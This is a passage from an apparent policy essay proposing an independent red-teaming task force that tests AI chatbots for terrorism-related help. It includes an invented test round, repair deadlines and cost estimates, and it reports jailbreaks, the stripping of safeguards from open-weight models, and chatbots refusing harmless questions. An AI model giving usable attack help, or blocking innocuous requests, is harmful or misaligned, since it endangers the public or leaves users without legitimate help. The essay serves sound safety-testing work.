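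| GIFCT | A non-profit with a board of technology companies | Companies that meet six criteria | Hashes and incident alerts | Original files and users' data | Members; yearly totals for the public | Each member decides what to remove |
| Frontier Model Forum | A non-profit formed by developers | Large developers, six so far | Warnings about flaws, threats and dangerous abilities | The warnings, from all outsiders | Members | Each member decides what to repair |
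| OpenAI and Anthropic's exchange | None | The two companies | Access to models on sale, and findings | Unreleased models | The public | No agreed step |
| AILuminate | MLCommons, a consortium | Developers and researchers | Practice prompts and general rules | Hidden prompts and the grader | The public, unless the developer opts out | A lower grade |
| Nuclear classifier | A US agency, with Anthropic | One developer so far | Signs of a dangerous conversation | Nuclear secrets and users' conversations | The two partners; summary figures for the public | Adjustment and another test |
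| GAO's audit | Congress's investigators | Nobody joins; GAO picks the chatbots | Findings and the companies' replies | Prompts, and which chatbot did what | The public | No penalty |
| INPO | The nuclear operators' own institute | American nuclear operators | Lessons from inspections | Scores, from the public | Operators and their insurer | Embarrassment and higher premiums |
| ASIAS | MITRE, a neutral non-profit | Aircraft operators, more than 220 so far | Pooled incident records | Names | Each member sees its own record and the average | Voluntary remedies, which inspectors follow up |
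| DNA-screening repair | Microsoft's researchers, later IBBIS | Suppliers, software makers and biosecurity groups | Designs that evaded screening | Sensitive data, by tier | Partners first, the public 14 months later | Repair and another test |

Nearly all of these hosts withhold something that would help an attacker, embarrass a member or let a developer cheat. None of the hosts in AI can make a company fix a fault, whereas nuclear operators and airlines also answer to a regulator that can stop them operating.

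The arrangements differ most in how much they publish. Tech Against Terrorism names the models it fails, GAO did not disclose which chatbot had done what, and INPO keeps its scores within the industry. They also differ in size. The Frontier Model Forum keeps its circle small so that members will be frank, but ASIAS gets frank reports from more than 220 operators because a neutral organisation holds the records and removes the names. A terrorism task force could therefore admit many developers without revealing any developer's faults to its competitors.

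Few of the hosts check whether a repair worked. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* reports that Meta and Microsoft claimed to have fixed their chatbots after the CCDH study of violent teenagers' chats. Customers had to rely on the companies' word. The group that repaired DNA screening set the better precedent by rerunning its tests and publishing the result.

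### Three ways to run the test

Heath wants regular red teaming on terrorism, with some results public and others private, and suggests that GIFCT, Tech Against Terrorism or the UK's AI Security Institute could help run it. The choice among them determines who controls the test, because technology companies control GIFCT's board, Tech Against Terrorism is an outside organisation similar to a charity, and the institute is part of the UK government.

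Developers could each test their own models against a common specification that sets a taxonomy, grading rules and a minimum number of requests. This is close to what Tech Against Terrorism offered in July. An unreleased model never has to leave the company, engineers can repeat the test throughout training, and no outsider has to store dangerous answers. But each company would grade its own results, and it would know the requests in advance because it wrote them. If one company wrote harder requests than another, comparing their scores would mislead buyers.

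An independent host can give every model the same hidden requests and grade the answers by the same standard. It can also test models whose developers have not joined. But it has to pay for experts, protect a store of harmful answers, comply with the law in each country where its staff work, and persuade competing developers that it is fair.

Government officials who test models in secret can compare the answers with classified knowledge and have more legal protection than a charity. They can still publish some findings. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, gives general trends from two years of its tests. But industry-wide trends do not help a school choose a chatbot, and developers in rival countries may refuse to take part.

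The best testing arrangement depends on the subject. Self-testing suits work that must be repeated constantly or that requires a model's own files, including attempts to strip the safeguards from an open-weight model before its release. Hadley, writing in CTC Sentinel, the journal of West Point's counter-terrorism centre, thinks a competent team could find out within weeks whether the newest large models resist having their safeguards removed. He knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test.

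An independent host is well suited to running tests on guns, knives, homemade bombs, the choice of targets and recruitment, because experts can judge most answers without secret knowledge and buyers need to see the results. Governments should run the tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where outsiders may be unable to tell a working method from one that only sounds plausible. Private testers can find failures there too. Heath reports that Alice, a company that tests AI safety, repeatedly got operational guidance from leading models in February 2026. But a private tester who finds such a failure then holds some of the most dangerous text a model can produce.

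Government investigators could also repeat GAO's unannounced audits, which test the company as well as the model. Windeler and Rice describe a shooting that the perpetrator allegedly planned with ChatGPT. OpenAI's safety team had recommended contacting the local police, but the company did not, which is a kind of failure that a list of prompts would not reveal.

The independent host should maintain a single taxonomy covering all this work. Otherwise each tester could leave the awkward subjects to the others. Improvised chemical weapons, for example, might seem too crude for government weapons scientists to test and too dangerous for a charity, yet the models in the July pilot refused only about a third of requests about them.

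### One round of testing, with an invented model

Suppose a developer enters a closed model called Heron in the host's next round. Heron and all the numbers in this example are invented.

The round begins with the taxonomy. A panel of police officers, bomb technicians, academics and former extremists reviews recent plots and settles on 30 topics. The "threat intelligence pipeline" that Heath proposes would supply the panel with evidence. Companies and governments would report what they had seen, and analysts would check it and send the findings back to everyone who needed them. Banks and other industries already exchange warnings about cyberattacks in this way. GIFCT could run the pipeline, since it already sends alerts to its members.

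The experts then write 40 requests for each topic, or 1,200 in all. A computer divides them at random, as MLCommons does, into four sets of 300, each with ten requests per topic. The host uses one set in this round and keeps the others in reserve.

Heron receives each of the 300 requests in the three versions used in Tech Against Terrorism's July pilot (with a harmful purpose, with no stated purpose and with a research purpose), which makes 900 runs. The October round seems to have had a similar structure. ENTER.CO's *IA y terrorismo*, which relays an account in WIRED, describes more than 200 requests in three versions, and 209 requests in three versions would make the published total of 627. But in October, a version in which the user presented the request as a clandestine operation replaced the one with no stated purpose. The July version is better for a common test, because a request with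 no stated purpose shows how the model behaves by default.

Heron also receives 150 harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones, five per topic, which might include how background checks on gun buyers work. FORTRESS also uses paired requests to measure over-refusal. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that some users already complain of chatbots refusing innocuous requests, while some harmful ones get through.

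For each answer to a dangerous request, graders judge separately whether Heron agreed to help and whether the answer gave more than an ordinary web search would. Hadley recommends separating these judgements because the two failures need different remedies. A model that agrees to help but answers badly needs better refusals before it becomes more capable. In this example, an answer counts as usable only if Heron agreed to help and the answer went beyond the search.

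Software grades the answers first, and then people check the grades. At three minutes per answer, reading all 1,050 would take about 53 hours, which is practical for one model. MLCommons has 12,000 answers per model, so it can check only a small sample.

The graders find 12 usable answers:

| Topic | Runs | Usable answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting hold of firearms | 30 | 9 | 30% |
| The other 29 topics | 870 | 3 | 0.3% |
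| All topics | 900 | 12 | 1.3% |

An overall rate of 1.3 per cent would probably earn Heron the second-highest grade on AILuminate's scale, but anyone who asked it about buying an illegal gun would have a fair chance of getting help. This is why the host reports results by topic. The nine firearms answers came from six of the ten requests, because some requests succeeded in more than one version. With only ten requests, the host can be confident that the weakness exists, but the true share of requests that would succeed could be anywhere from about 26 to 88 per cent.

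Heron also refuses 18 of the 150 harmless questions, or 12 per cent, with a plausible range of 8 to 18 per cent. The host reports this figure alongside the failure rate but does not combine them, because a combined score would let a developer offset dangerous answers with helpful answers to harmless questions.

The developer receives a private report, as a nuclear plant does from INPO. The report lists the weak topic, the versions that succeeded, the severity of each answer, and substitutes for the hidden requests. The host also sends other developers a general warning that does not name Heron.

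The developer trains Heron to refuse more questions about firearms and asks for a retest. The host runs ten of the reserve requests on that topic in all three versions, and none of the 30 runs produces a usable answer. It also asks 40 new harmless questions about guns. Heron refuses 12, whereas the old version refused four. If those four are among the 12, chance alone would produce such a one-sided change less than one time in 100. The extra refusals make Heron safer but also less useful to hunters, novelists and police trainers.

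The host therefore asks for a narrower repair. For the final retest it uses the last 20 reserve requests on firearms, in 60 runs, and another 40 harmless questions. Heron gives no usable answers to the firearms requests and refuses five of the harmless questions. This is good evidence of improvement, since about six in ten firearms requests had succeeded before. It does not prove that the fault is gone, because a model that still failed on 14 per cent of such requests would pass all 20 about one time in 20. The experts have to write new firearms requests before the next round because this retest uses up the reserve.

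Finally, the host publishes Heron's name and version, a broad grade, the rate of over-refusal, and the results before and after the repair. Publishing both results gives developers credit for repairs and a reason to find their own mistakes before the host does. The host leaves Heron's weak topic out of the summary and gives only the average for firearms across all models.

### How long to allow for repairs

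The one day that Tech Against Terrorism allowed in October was too short, and the ten months that the DNA repair took would be too long. The 90 days common in computer security is a better starting point. However, software companies often have to wait for customers to install an update, while the developer of a closed model can change it for everyone at once, so 60 days should usually be enough. That figure is a judgement, and the host could revise it after a few rounds.

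| What the host finds | When it tells the developer | Time to repair | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A complete answer on a mass-casualty subject from a closed model | The same day | 7 days to block such answers, 60 to repair the model | Both results, by day 60 |
| Any other usable answer from a closed model | In the full report | 60 days | Both results, by day 60 |
| A usable answer from an open-weight model before its release | The same day | Until the developer releases the model | The result, on release |
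| A usable answer from an open-weight model after its release | The same day | None, since nobody can recall the copies | A broad grade at once, without the weak topic |

The seven-day block could be a crude filter that refuses too much, as long as the developer replaces it later. A developer could appeal a grade within the first 14 days to an expert who does not work for the host. The deadline would keep running during the appeal, since otherwise a developer could delay publication by appealing every grade.

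The host would publish on day 60 even if the developer had done nothing. The host should not try to forbid a model's release, because a joint promise to withhold models is risky under competition law and the evidence from one round would often be too weak to justify forbidding a release. Each developer would decide for itself whether to release its model, knowing that customers would soon see the result.

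### Long conversations and agents

Heron's 900 answers don't show how it behaves after the tenth message. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tested four chatbots in sustained conversations in May and June 2026. In roughly one attempt in three, the chatbot produced harmful content or helped to produce it. The tests covered six kinds of harm from a Canadian bill, so this is not a failure rate for terrorism, but it shows how much a test of single answers can miss.

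*Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation that studies extremism, examines how conversations with chatbots develop. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop*, the chatbots' safeguards did not reliably become stronger as the user moved closer to harmful action. Claude was the main exception. The institute measured what the chatbots wrote, not whether any user changed their mind.

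The Christchurch Call Foundation has run Elevate, its benchmark of conversations, on 11 chatbots. In The Wayfinder's *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Rice reports that the best models, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, almost never encouraged an extremist grievance. Smaller and open-source models did less well. A model failed a conversation if most judges failed it. The judges could not agree consistently on whether a model should have sent a user to a crisis service, so the foundation described those results but left them out of the pass rate.

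A task force could take the same approach, with experts and simulated users holding a fixed number of long conversations with each model. The host would report how many of these conversations reached a dangerous goal, separately from the score for single answers, which is easier to compare between models. Steel and colleagues also tested the developers' interfaces for programmers separately from the consumer websites, and the host should do the same.

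AI agents need another test because they can search, fill in forms and send messages, so they might do harm without writing anything dangerous. The host could give an agent a task inside a closed simulation of the internet, with invented shops and accounts, and record how many harmful steps it completed before it stopped. These tests take longer to write than prompts, so a new task force could reasonably leave them to the developers for the first year.

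### Open-weight developers and stripped models

The developer of an open-weight model may see no reason to join, but the host can still download the model and test it without exposing the hidden prompts. Testing is most valuable before the developer publishes the files, because nobody can repair the downloaded copies afterwards.

According to Hadley, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI offered its Kimi K3 model as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published the model's files on 27 July. Within those 11 days, the British and American institutes assessed its abilities in cyberattacks and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop an exploit. They had no comparable test for terrorism. LBC reports that Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to make such a delay routine by giving accredited testers their open-weight models before releasing them. A delay of two or three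 weeks would be a small burden on a developer, which could still fix any problems the testers found.

A good score on a safety test before release is weak evidence that an open-weight model will stay safe, because attackers can soon get copies with the safeguards removed. The University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that researchers at Waterloo and the non-profit FAR.AI tried to defeat the safeguards of 21 leading open-weight models and succeeded with all of them. According to ENTER.CO, a stripped version of a new model took more than 24 days on average to appear online in 2024, and now takes less than three.

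A stripped model hardly ever refuses, so it would be more useful to measure the information it can provide than how often it refuses. Before release, a developer could strip the safeguards from its own model in a secure laboratory and have experts compare its answers with the results of a web search. If the stripped model offered nothing beyond the search, releasing the model would add little danger, however easily someone could alter it. If it offered a great deal more, the developer could remove dangerous material from the training data, a step that Tech Against Terrorism recommends in The National's *Test shows AI models likely to give advice for terrorist attacks* (2026). Hadley would go further and limit or refuse the release of a highly capable model whose safeguards are easy to remove.

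Even this leaves out developers who ignore the task force and copies that already exist. GIFCT's *Artificial Intelligence Working Group Report* (2025) concedes that safeguards can rarely prevent determined misuse. The task force can make ordinary chatbots less helpful to the many people who would never look for a model with its safeguards removed. Dealing with people who do look for one is a job for the companies that host the files and for the police.

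### Why a developer would join

Developers cannot avoid testing by staying out of the task force, since Tech Against Terrorism rated 134 models without setting up a membership. Some companies' terms of use may forbid benchmarking, but buyers would want to know if a company refused. A developer that joins gets a test before release, a set of practice prompts, help from terrorism experts, and a say in the rules. The host should warn non-members as well as members, and give both the same 60 days for repairs.

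Hadley mainly hopes that customers will reward safe models. His organisation argues that "informed buyers move companies faster than rules do." This is plausible for schools and businesses, which compare products before signing a contract, but less so for individuals, who probably choose a chatbot because it is free or already on their phone. Governments could add to the pressure by asking for published safety test results whenever they buy an AI service.

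Lawyers may advise companies against joining the task force, because a written report of a fault could help the victims of an attack to sue. But a company that has repaired the fault and passed a retest also has a dated record that it acted. The legal risk from these records is greatest for a company that received a warning and did nothing.

Some developers will use the taxonomy and the warnings without contributing, and the task force should mostly allow this. One company's use of a taxonomy doesn't limit another's, and it may make a weak model safer. GIFCT's working group found that few small AI companies take part in joint safety work, so charging them for the basic material would keep out those that most need it. The host could instead charge for services that take up its experts' time, such as tests before release, and base the fee on the developer's revenue.

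A more serious kind of free rider spends nothing on safety while its careful competitors protect the industry's reputation. AI developers lack the common insurer and regulator that the nuclear industry has, so their only sanction is publication, which works poorly on a company that does not mind being known for a model that answers everything.

### What it would cost, and who should pay

Hadley told CBS News that his organisation could "do this benchmark for $500". That may well cover sending the requests to the models and grading the answers with software, but people's time costs far more. The estimate below is for one round with 20 models like Heron. Its expert rate of $100 an hour and its number of hours are both assumptions.

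| Task | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models and the grading software | None | $500 |
| Updating the taxonomy: 15 experts for two days | 240 | $24,000 |
| Writing 300 requests and 150 harmless questions, one hour each | 450 | $45,000 |
| Reading 21,000 answers, three minutes each | 1,050 | $105,000 |
| Reports, disputes and retests, 25 hours per model | 500 | $50,000 |
| Long conversations, 40 hours per model | 800 | $80,000 |
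| Total | 3,040 | $304,500 |

On these assumptions, Hadley's $500 is about a six-hundredth of the total. Reading the answers is the largest expense and the one on which the host could save the most. If people read only the one answer in ten that the software flagged, the cost of reading would fall to about $10,500. Before making this change, the host should compare the software with human graders for a round or two to find out how many dangerous answers the software misses.

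Two rounds a year would cost about $609,000. Four permanent staff at an assumed $150,000 each would bring the total to about $1.2 million, less than two-fifths of what GIFCT spent in 2025. Secure storage, insurance and legal advice would cost extra. The largest developers could easily pay this, but it is a large sum for a charity, so a charitable host could come to depend on funding from the companies it grades.

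Tech Against Terrorism wants governments and developers to share the cost of independent benchmarks. But a developer might cut its contribution after a bad result, and a government might lose interest or use its money to steer the test towards groups it dislikes. Heath recommends permanent programmes for government work on AI and terrorism, because legislators can easily drop funding attached to another bill.

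The host could limit this pressure by signing multi-year funding agreements with fees that do not depend on results. It could also take no more than a fifth of its budget from any one source, so that it could survive losing its largest funder. An endowment like the one Microsoft gave IBBIS would be safer still, though a single company should not provide all of it.

Influence can come from sources other than money, so the host also needs a board that can overrule its staff. Developers should have some seats, because they know what is practical, but fewer than half, unlike at GIFCT. Terrorism experts, civil liberties groups and independent statisticians could fill the rest. Members with a financial interest in a model, including the host's director, should not take part in decisions about its grade. Every two years or so, the board could pay another group to test a few of the same models with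 its own prompts. A second set of results would be the most likely way to find out whether the host's funders were getting better grades than they deserved.
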